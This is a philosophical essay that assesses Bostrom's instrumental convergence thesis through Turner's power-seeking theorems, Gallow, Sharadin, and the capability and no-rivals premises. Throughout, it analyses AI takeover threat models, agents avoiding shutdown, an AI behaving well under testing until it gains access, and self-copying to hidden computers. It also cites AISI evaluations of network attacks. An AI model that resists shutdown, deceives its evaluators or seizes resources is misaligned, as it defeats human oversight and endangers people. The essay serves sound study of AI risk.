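An agent may care less about benefits the longer it has to wait for them. If it discounts at a rate of r per year, it values a benefit due in t years at e^(-rt) times the full amount. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that probes can reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed. The discount grows exponentially and must eventually outweigh that growth, so one might expect the agent to stop expanding at that point.

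Bostrom's answer, in footnote 17, is that the agent discounts future costs as well. Suppose it is considering a probe to be launched T years from now, which costs C at launch and yields B after a further D years. Seen from today, the benefit is worth B × e^(-r(T+D)) and the cost is C × e^(-rT). Dividing both by e^(-rT) leaves a simple condition for launching:

> B × e^(-rD) > C

The result does not depend on the launch date T, so if a probe is worth launching today, an identical one is worth launching in a hundred million years.

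Whether the first probe is worth launching depends on the discount rate. Suppose the benefit is a million times the cost and arrives after 100 years. At 1 per cent a year, the agent values the benefit at about 368,000 times the cost, so it launches the probe. At 15 per cent, it values the benefit at only about 0.31 times the cost, so it doesn't. The threshold is the natural logarithm of one million divided by 100, or about 13.8 per cent.

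Bostrom is right that discounting gives an agent no reason to stop once it has started, as long as B, C and D stay the same. He doesn't show that every agent would start, and in footnote 16 he concedes that a very high discount rate could discourage a singleton from investing in a technology.

The delay differs between agents. If the pi agent is content for digits to exist anywhere, a probe at the edge of its territory only has to reach the next star and start computing. But the agent that cares only about its home planet has to wait for the results to come back. At a discount rate of 1 per cent and with the same million-to-one return, it will accept a delay of up to about 1,380 years. Even at nearly the speed of light, a probe could make a round trip in that time only to stars within about 690 light years, so this agent would stop after covering a tiny part of the galaxy.

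That limit doesn't protect anyone living inside it. Impatience doesn't help much either, because the resources nearest the agent are on Earth. An agent that discounts the future at 15 per cent a year would not pursue resources in other star systems, but it would still accept an investment that returned 1.2 times what it put in within a year. It might be more interested in nearby resources, such as a power station, than a patient agent would be.

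### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Even an agent with a small goal could keep finding uses for more resources. In footnote 18, Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would keep checking as long as nothing else offered higher expected utility.

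Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if it has 32 correct paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. It starts with a 1 per cent doubt that it has succeeded, and each test, with any repairs that follow, cuts that doubt to a tenth. The first test raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which adds 0.009 to expected utility. The second adds 0.0009. Every further test adds something, so if testing has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop.

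Now suppose each test uses up one billionth of full utility. The seventh test adds nine billionths, so the agent runs it. The eighth would add only nine tenths of a billionth, which is less than it uses up, so the agent stops after seven. If each test used up more utility, the agent would stop sooner.

| Cost of each test, as a share of full utility | Number of tests before the agent stops |
|---|---|
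| Nothing | It never stops |
| One billionth | 7 |
| One millionth | 4 |
| One thousandth | 1 |
| One hundredth | 0 |

In an empty world, the agent could run more tests without giving anything up, because it has no other use for electricity or steel. But if it takes other people's steel to build more testing equipment, they may retaliate, and even a one-in-a-billion chance that they melt down the paperclips would lower its expected utility by a billionth of the maximum. The threat of being switched off would deter it less, because the paperclips already exist and it would lose only the tests it hadn't run. Bostrom says that the agent "could" pursue unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant cost. Resistance is a relevant cost, so the example relies on the premise that the agent has no rivals.

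Hostile neighbours could also give the agent a reason to arm itself, even if their resistance ends the pointless checking. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they will destroy the paperclips anyway, a wall that removed the danger would be worth almost 0.01, over ten million times as much as the eighth test.

The pi agent supports the scale premise better. If it values every digit equally, a small fixed downside to each computer won't make it stop adding more. But it also has more to lose, since anything that might get it shut down puts all its future digits at risk.

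### Why a useful thing may go unpursued

These examples assume an agent with a single goal and no constraints. For agents that also care about other things, they don't answer Thorstad's objection that a subgoal being useful doesn't mean an agent will pursue it, let alone pursue it to a catastrophic degree.

Some people try to close this gap by saying that future AI systems will be misaligned, meaning roughly that they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that the term is too broad, since a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to be misaligned in a more extreme way. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

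The pi agent meets this requirement by definition. Thorstad discusses some examples that might suggest training could produce something similar in other agents. One agent, rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when it had plenty and ignored the chests.

He thinks these systems are too simple for us to learn much from them about a superintelligence. To show the difference, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

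This is some evidence that a system can follow the intention behind a badly worded goal, but weak evidence about how it would act over months of work, with real opportunities and nobody asking whether its plan was acceptable. A system could also know what people want without wanting it itself. Turner (2022) makes this point in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* with the example of an AI told to prove a mathematical conjecture. The AI might correctly predict that people would object to its turning the planet into computers, and do it anyway because that raised its chance of finding a proof.

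Turner's AI is as single-minded as the pi agent, and anyone defending Bostrom's general thesis would have to say how common such agents are.

### What the theorem on keeping options open shows

We can make progress without knowing an agent's goal by counting goals, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent moving between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which sets the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total score, with later rewards discounted.

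They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. More exactly, the power of a state s is

> POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent could get from that state, R(s) is the reward for the state itself, and γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

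Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

Their main results show that an agent tends to do better by keeping more options. Suppose a patient agent cares only about which state it ends up in. It can allow itself to be shut down, which is one end state, or stay on and reach any of nine others. In nine tenths of the possible ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten states, the highest reward is on one of the nine that require staying on, so avoiding shutdown is optimal.

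The theorem covers more complicated cases as long as the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. "Most" here means that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of rearranging them favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

Turner and colleagues don't say when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and they leave the step from optimal policies to trained systems for later work. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. In his thesis, Turner extends the results to many decision procedures, including non-optimal ones, as long as changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. He predicts that most possible objectives would give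 a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction is much stronger than the theorem about options, which concerns one agent in a model with no opponents that adapt to what it does.

### Thorstad's three objections to the theorem

Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Seeking power, as Turner and colleagues define it, doesn't explain this either, because even an agent whose goal is to save the whales might want to be in the best possible position to achieve it.

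The best reply is that avoiding shutdown can itself cause conflict, since an agent with a harmless goal may still want to stay on when its operators want it off. But this supports only a limited subgoal. The agent might be satisfied with a spare copy on another server, and the theorem doesn't show that it would also need the rest of the world's computers.

Thorstad's second objection is that there might be an easy fix. The designers could replace the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. He suggests that these states could represent counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so the designers could use it to keep the agent from doing harm.

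A defender of the theorem could accept this or say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, because one way of counting sheep is much like another. Thorstad thinks either answer is damaging. The first means the danger is easy to remove, and the second means that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

A better answer to Dreamland than either of these is that a real Dreamland would have to run on a computer, and an agent that stayed outside could run the same program if it had a similar computer. The outside world would then contain a copy of Dreamland's options along with many others, so the theorem would favour staying out. But this reply doesn't justify the method of counting, which still treats every arrangement of rewards as equally relevant, although hardly anyone would build or train an agent to care intensely about the difference between two sheep.

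Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and we may learn little about what those are by counting the ways they could be rearranged. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more arrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

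I would put more weight on this objection than on the other two if training reliably produced the values people intended. If it doesn't, the space of possible goals matters more, because the agent could end up with goals its designers never intended. The theorem contains no model of training, so we can't use it to tell whether training is reliable. It also adds little to what we know about the pi agent, whose values we have stipulated.

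### Gallow's test with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices a superintelligence would favour if its desires were random. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue, but he stresses what the agent would have to give up in the pursuit. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

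Gallow then describes each possible world by how well it would satisfy the agent's desires, and makes three assumptions about our uncertainty. First, we expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well. Second, the agent is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount. Third, learning how much the agent likes one world gives us no information about how much it likes another. On these assumptions, for any two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second, however good or bad they may look to us.

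With three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to be the best option. If desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts with more certain outcomes. An act with a certain outcome has the value of one world, which may be very high or very low. An act with four equally likely outcomes has the average value of four worlds, which varies half as much, so it is less often the best option.

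Gallow finds that the agent is also biased toward keeping its present desires in many decisions, and toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose from nine others. If each of the ten prizes is equally likely to be its favorite, it will wait nine times out of ten.

This looks like Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. He imagines an agent that can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play, even though playing may kill it. He also points out that a world without humans might offer fewer choices, since other agents tend to give an agent more decisions to make.

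The bias towards keeping one's desires is the closest match to Bostrom's list, but even that is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The most promising reply to Gallow is that resources are one of the main things that give an agent more choices later. His prize game doesn't include money, but if the agent could wait and earn enough to buy any of the nine prizes, the same reasoning would favour earning. A defender of Bostrom would have to add that resources usually give an agent more choices in this way, which seems true when getting them takes little effort and carries little risk.

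The assumption that desires about different worlds are independent is also very strong. If the pi agent likes a world with a trillion digits of pi, it will also like a world with the same digits and one more cloud over Paris. An agent with Gallow's random desires might love the first and hate the second. Goals normally link desires about different worlds, so that some means are useful in many of them. But anyone who replaces random desires with goals like the pi agent's has to explain why real systems would have such goals, so Gallow's conclusion that this needs empirical work still holds.

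### More than a moderate amount

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* more directly challenges the scale premise, the claim that acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal. Bostrom's argument depends on this claim, and Sharadin asks what "promote" means.

If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we need to specify what the action is being compared with. Suppose a job applicant is sure to get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but doesn't make it more likely than it would otherwise have been. Sharadin therefore compares an action with a particular alternative. Writing to the head promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to someone who would turn him down, but not compared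 with writing to the dean.

Applied to resources, this separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help an agent with almost any goal, but that is dangerous only if those are its only two options. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous more often, but Sharadin says there are many goals it doesn't help with. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would do worse with the million.

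Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. An extra dollar in the bank doesn't bring the world any closer to one in which he has his gum. This account doesn't support Bostrom's argument, but on its own it is a poor account of means. Buying a ladder doesn't make a ceiling any more painted, yet it is a sensible first step toward painting it. Supporters of the account usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the question of alternatives.

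Bostrom's paperclip example suggests a reply about the gum. A million dollars might raise the chance of success very slightly, by paying for a taxi if the shop is about to close or for someone to check the packet. If an agent loses nothing by acting and has no other goals, even that slight improvement is reason enough to want the money. Sharadin suspects that such reasons would usually be extremely weak, and the calculation with the tests supports him, since a loss of one billionth was enough to outweigh them. He is therefore right unless the agent loses nothing at all by acting, in which case Bostrom is right.

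Sharadin recognizes that goals like calculating pi are harder for his argument because the agent can never finish them. One of his two answers is that Bostrom hasn't shown that most superintelligent agents would have open-ended goals. This is a fair challenge to the general thesis, but it doesn't make an agent with such a goal any safer.

His other answer is that having extreme resources may be useful even when trying to get them isn't. Pursuing them is usually harder than pursuing a moderate amount, and can go wrong in more ways, some of them disastrous. If the pi agent tried to seize a country's data centres and failed, it could be left unable to compute any more digits, while renting a few more machines would be slow but safe.

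Whether Sharadin's answer applies to an agent depends on the source of the difficulty. Some of it comes from immature technology, which a superintelligence might improve. Much of the rest comes from other people, who own the data centres and can defend them. A singleton with working probes would have few of these problems, so it has little reason under Sharadin's answer to settle for a moderate amount. Tarsney singles out nearly absolute power as the strongest case for convergence, and an agent without it would still have to take these problems seriously.

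## Checking whether intelligence brings enough power

The pi agent would have less reason to settle for a moderate amount of resources if it had technology that nobody else could match. The capability premise is that it could use its intelligence to gain such technology. Bostrom's 2012 definition of intelligence covers only reasoning and planning, but later in the paper he writes about von Neumann probes, "mature technology" and molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects molecule by molecule. Four claims must be true for an agent to get from reasoning to these technologies, and then to control.

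- Discovery: it can find the technology by reasoning alone.
- Construction: it can get the materials, machines and experiments needed to build it.
- Timing: it can do this before others respond.
- Superiority: what it builds outweighs what everyone else has.

Someone in a prison cell could design a new weapon without being able to build it, and a government could build a weapon that its neighbours already have. Evidence for one of these claims may therefore be no evidence for the others.

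### What Bostrom claimed in 2012 and in 2003

Bostrom had already discussed this kind of power in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in 2003. He doesn't cite it in the 2012 paper, where he claims much less.

| Claim | 2012 paper | 2003 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Partly argued: better reasoning makes success more likely, and a superintelligence might exploit unknown physics | Asserted as likely for any technology that people can now foresee |
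| Construction | Treated as a condition: "Once von Neumann probes can be built" | Asserted, with no account of laboratories or factories |
| Timing | Left out | Asserted: the technology would come "speedily" |
| Superiority | Part of the definition of a singleton, and otherwise only a possibility | Asserted as "quite possibly" true |

The argument depends heavily on the condition in the construction row. An agent needs industry to build Bostrom's first probe, and he doesn't say how it would get that industry. He also grants in a footnote that developing a technology may take more resources than it is worth, even for a singleton.

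In the 2003 essay, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Such an intellect is a superb scientist, so much of the discovery claim follows from the definition. The 2012 definition doesn't guarantee scientific ability at that level. Bostrom remarks in the same paper that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain, so one could be brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at engineering.

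In 2003, Bostrom expected technologies that included very powerful computers, space probes, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days. The first superintelligence might then be able to bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it. Even one confined to an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to let it out. As preliminary evidence, he cites an experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a person played the AI.

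So Bostrom had asserted all four claims nine years before the 2012 paper. His brief argument for them is that a superintelligence would be better at research than any human, perhaps better than all humans together, and so would quickly produce the technology. He calls the essay a "cartoonish sketch" and doesn't discuss what equipment the research would require or how long the experiments would take, so citing the essay would not have filled the gap in the 2012 paper.

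### Whether more intelligence means more power

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, says he thinks Bostrom wrongly assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Humanity's spectacular rise followed a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity, but a much larger increase before humans existed had no such effect. Bostrom expects an advanced AI to be to us as we are to mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were instead to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

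Davis's comparison of elephants and mice shows that a bigger brain needn't bring power, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control mice's lives. It is weaker evidence about a large advantage in planning and invention, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Elephants aren't much better than mice at designing machines, and Davis himself says that nobody knows how brain size relates to intelligence across species. The history is a bigger problem for Bostrom, because it suggests that intelligence brought great power only above a certain level, and nobody knows whether there is another such level above ours.

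The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Davis had attacked stronger claims than Bostrom's. For example, Bostrom never says that intelligence can produce omnipotence. The reply is fair to the 2012 paper, where he says only that superintelligent agents could be extremely powerful. It would be a poor defence of the 2003 essay, because the agent described there can bring about almost any outcome and thwart all opposition, which is close to omnipotence.

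Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate intelligence from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power has to increase with them, because people can limit what a capable system can access.

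This distinction shows the gap in the 2012 paper, but some of the history behind it doesn't support the sceptics. Other animals lived among the same ores and forests as early humans but never built steam engines, so intelligence was probably necessary for human power, even though people took a very long time to turn it into machines. Whether an AI would need as long depends on how much of that time people spent thinking and how much they spent trying things out.

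### How far thinking can replace experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar limit wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organizations, as in drug testing and economic policy, because societies probably won't let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly.

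Part of this limit comes from needing permission, which an agent trying to seize power might not ask for. The rest is physical. If an engine has to run for a thousand hours before anyone knows whether it is reliable, a cleverer tester can't shorten the test.

The strongest reply comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would lose a contest with superhuman AI. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they concede that the need for experiments would hold back even very fast minds. They compare this to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times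 as fast.

The same calculation works for research. If a fraction w of a project is spent waiting for the physical world, and an agent thinks s times as fast as people do, then

> new duration = old duration × (w + (1 − w) / s)

Suppose a project would take people ten years, and an agent thinks a thousand times as fast as they do. The last column assumes that the agent's better thinking also removes four fifths of the waiting.

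| Share of the project spent waiting | Faster thinking only | Faster thinking and less waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 years and 2 days | 1 year and 2 days |
| 10 per cent | 1 year and 3 days | 76 days |
| 1 per cent | 40 days | 11 days |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, and thought can't shorten the wait, thinking a thousand times faster only cuts the total time by about half. Yudkowsky and Soares expect thought to shorten the wait a great deal. An agent might realize that old observations already contain the answer, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its best guesses is right.

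One of their examples is Einstein's theory of general relativity. By their count, eight years passed before it was tested on new data, but careful thinkers could already tell that it was right because it correctly predicted the motion of Mercury, which Newton's theory did not. This is good evidence for the discovery claim in a field where precise observations already existed, but much weaker evidence about engineering, because Einstein didn't have to build anything that worked.

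Their other main example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. These savings, about 13 and 10 per cent, are far smaller than those in the table. The project's last two years support their case better, because researchers mapped most of the genome then, using improved methods and equipment. But the improvements came only after years of work on the project.

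The share of time spent waiting will differ from one technology to another, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate it, as Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out. Epoch, a research organization that studies trends in AI, finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts. But it questions whether enough of these systems could build nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years. It suggests choosing one technology, fixing the number, speed and equipment of the AIs, and then estimating how long they would need to build it.

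Epoch knows of only one public analysis of this kind. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. But he assumed an economy with abundant robot labour, so his result is an estimate of how fast an agent could expand once it had the robots. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked through the physics of replicating probes and argued that humanity could launch a project to colonize the reachable universe within decades. Their work makes Bostrom's condition about probes more credible, but it doesn't show that a new superintelligence could meet that condition quickly.

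Epoch also describes how Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but no rocket reached space until 41 years later. A superintelligence would presumably start building sooner than people did, so its delay could be much shorter.

### Getting machines, materials and helpers

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI connected to the internet could get people to act for it in the physical world by paying, tricking, threatening or simply asking them. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who run their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

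These examples show that software can affect the physical world, but not that it could build new technology on a large scale. A crime boss who gives orders from a cell usually had an organization before he went in, and his control over it hasn't freed him. Getting hundreds of people to come to a parade is also much easier than getting them to spend years building a factory without knowing its purpose.

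The agent's owners might provide the equipment themselves because they want the results. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory equipment through a computer. This is part of his definition of powerful AI, so it isn't evidence that anyone will build such a system. But it makes the first part of the construction claim much easier to believe, because the agent wouldn't have to steal a laboratory if its owners had given it access to one.

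Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organizations give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This would catch a clumsy agent, but one that understood the test could behave well until it had the access it wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem and say developers can use AI to detect deception. They may be right, but only if the detection works against an agent that plans better than its inspectors.

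Even willing owners can supply only what industry can make. An article in Nautilus objects to forecasts of huge computing clusters and robot workforces on the ground that expanding production of an advanced product requires expanding production of all its components. It adds that CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider. Molecular manufacturing might avoid long supply chains by making complicated things from simple materials, but the agent would have to build the first molecular factory using existing supply chains.

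### Evidence from tests in 2026

Tests of current systems give some idea of where skill at reasoning turns readily into practical results, though they can't settle what a superintelligence could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI cyber capabilities since 2023. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about a model made by Anthropic. In one test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done so even once.

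In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. These samples are small. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

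The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Their absence matters a great deal for a plan with many steps. If monitoring had given defenders a 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the chance of getting past all of them would be 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19 per cent, and a 60 per cent success rate would fall to about 12 per cent. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

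The results give some support to the construction claim, because an agent that can take over other people's computers has a way to get resources its owners didn't give it. They provide no evidence about whether it can discover new technology. They also can't support the timing claim, because nobody in the simulation was there to respond. Nor can they support the superiority claim, because a company's network is far weaker than a state.

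The evidence from laboratory work is less favourable to the capability premise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues used a randomized controlled trial to test whether language models helped novices with practical work in a biology laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and were either short or had ten participants or fewer. The trial found no significant benefit from using mid-2025 models, even though leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

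This result is a reason not to infer practical power from test scores. An agent that has to work through inexperienced helpers may find that they can't carry out its instructions, which counts against an easy version of the construction claim. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that the models gave no help, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues also studied how much a model helps a novice, not what an AI could do by directing experts or controlling the equipment itself. The trial doesn't test the discovery claim, because the novices were learning established skills.

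The difference between the two results is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Software can practise against a simulated network thousands of times and find out at once whether it has succeeded, while each laboratory attempt takes time and somebody has to do it by hand. Intelligence may therefore bring power over computers long before it does so over the physical world.

### Speed and the strength of everyone else

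Davis says that running a machine faster only saves time, because a machine a tenth as fast could do all the same things in ten times as long. This is a good objection to the idea that speed alone makes a new kind of mind, but the timing claim is about saving time. An agent that does ten years of work in one can finish a technology when a rival with the same plan has done only a tenth of the work.

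It may still be too slow, because people only have to notice what the agent is doing and cut off its power, not build the same technology themselves. A lead of nine years over its rivals would be useless if its operators could discover the project after six months. Davis suggests fitting every such machine with an off switch that it can neither find nor block, and thinks this would be easy. It might be easy for a single robot, but it would be harder for software that had already copied itself to computers its operators didn't know about.

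Copies of an AI could also make up for a lack of new technology. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs of human ability might defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. It compares them to a huge, growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. If those people would be alarming, a similar number of AIs without bodies should be too.

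This argument is easier to accept than a story about nanotechnology because it requires no discoveries, but it does require computers. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that an extra copy of an AI would cost almost nothing, not counting the hardware to run it. If each copy needs one advanced chip, a hundred million copies need a hundred million chips, which other people own at the start. The agent would have to buy, rent or seize them, and doing so at that scale would make the agent much easier to notice.

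Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could be meaningfully more capable than people with AI help. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an agent couldn't count on foreseeing how governments would react or on talking its handlers into releasing it. But their analysis excludes military AI, so their case is weakest where the superiority claim matters most. Their case also assumes that people have helpful AI systems good enough to keep up with the agent, which depends on how closely matched competing developers are.

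Yudkowsky and Soares call their chapter on the contest "We'd Lose", and *Resources for Chapter 6* lists among its topics how long a superintelligence would need to develop a decisive technological advantage. Their book also tells a detailed story of an AI takeover, though Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they present it only as an example. A review in Lawfare says they leave unsettled whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed. A plausible story can show that an AI might win, but to show that it probably would, Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to say how often its opponents would notice in time and how much force those opponents could use against it.

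## Checking the premise that there are no rivals

How much technology the pi agent needs depends on who is trying to stop it. The no-rivals premise is that nobody can stop it, which could be true for three different reasons.

- Stipulation: whoever describes the case assumes that the agent has no opposition.
- A lead: the agent is so far ahead that its rivals can't stop it, though they still exist and may be catching up.
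- Victory: the agent starts out with rivals who could stop it, and then defeats them, wins them over or absorbs them.

A thought experiment can stipulate that an agent has no rivals, but that isn't evidence about a real agent. Anyone who claims that an agent will have a lead has to say how far apart the competitors are and how long the gap will last. If the claim is that the agent will win, they also have to explain how the party that starts out weaker ends up stronger.

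In the 2012 paper, Bostrom stipulates that there are no rivals. He mentions a lead over rivals only once, in section 2.3, and hardly discusses defeating them. He comes closest with the subgoal of eliminating threats and, in section 2.2, with agents that rewrite their goals to enforce deals with one another. Such deals could be a way of absorbing rivals, but he offers them as a reason why an agent might change its goals and doesn't connect them with power.

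A leader could make its lead permanent by keeping others from catching up, as Bostrom imagines in his 2005 note, but only if it acted while still ahead. Bostrom also sets a demanding standard for having no rivals. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. By the same standard, an AI that controlled every computer in one country would still have rivals in neighboring countries.

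### Why unlimited acquisition can't explain the absence of rivals

One might try to fill this gap with a claim Bostrom does argue for, that a singleton would acquire resources without limit. The reasoning would go like this.

1. An agent that faces no opposition will try to acquire resources without limit.
2. An agent that acquires resources without limit will become too strong for anyone to oppose.
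3. Therefore the agent will face no opposition.

Both premises may be true, but the argument is circular because the first applies only to an agent that already faces no opposition. Suppose instead that the pi agent's neighbours can shut it down. It limits itself to what they will tolerate, so it never becomes too strong for them to shut down. This outcome is as consistent with both premises as a takeover is.

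A defender could avoid the circularity by supposing that the agent starts with limited resources and gains power gradually. It could buy a few more computers, become a little harder to oppose, and then find it safe to buy more. Each step would rely on strength gained in earlier ones. But each step also has to be worthwhile despite the opposition the agent faces at the time, and an argument about a singleton, which has no rivals, can't show that.

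How fast the agent grows also matters. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of what everyone else holds. If its holdings grow by 20 per cent a year and theirs by 3 per cent, it needs about 45 years to catch up, which gives governments plenty of time to tax it, break it up or switch it off. If its holdings double every month, it needs only ten months, but a company that doubled its factories every month would attract attention long before then.

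### Latecomers, equals and unseen superintelligences

Bostrom names three circumstances in which other agents might weaken the case for acquisition, but discusses each in only a sentence or two. They deserve more discussion because they affect the forecast in quite different ways.

Bostrom's latecomer finds that others have already taken the stars and planets. Any AI is in a similar position on Earth today, because people already own the power stations, chip factories and data centres. The rest of the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter, but people also own the launch sites needed to reach it.

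The pi agent can still expand, since owners sell and rent things, but it must either trade with the owners or overcome them. Ownership of a data centre restrains the agent only if somebody can enforce it, so arriving late matters much less to an agent that is far stronger than everybody who arrived before it.

Competition between equals may make acquisition less worthwhile, as Bostrom suggests, but it can also lead agents to acquire more. The 2005 note cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which, without a singleton, a race to colonize space uses up the racers' shared resources. An agent that holds back in such a race loses whatever the others take.

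So having equal rivals doesn't reliably make an agent seek fewer resources, but it does make any one agent less likely to end up with everything. This counts against the forecast that the pi agent will control the world. Humans could still be badly off among several superintelligences racing for the same matter.

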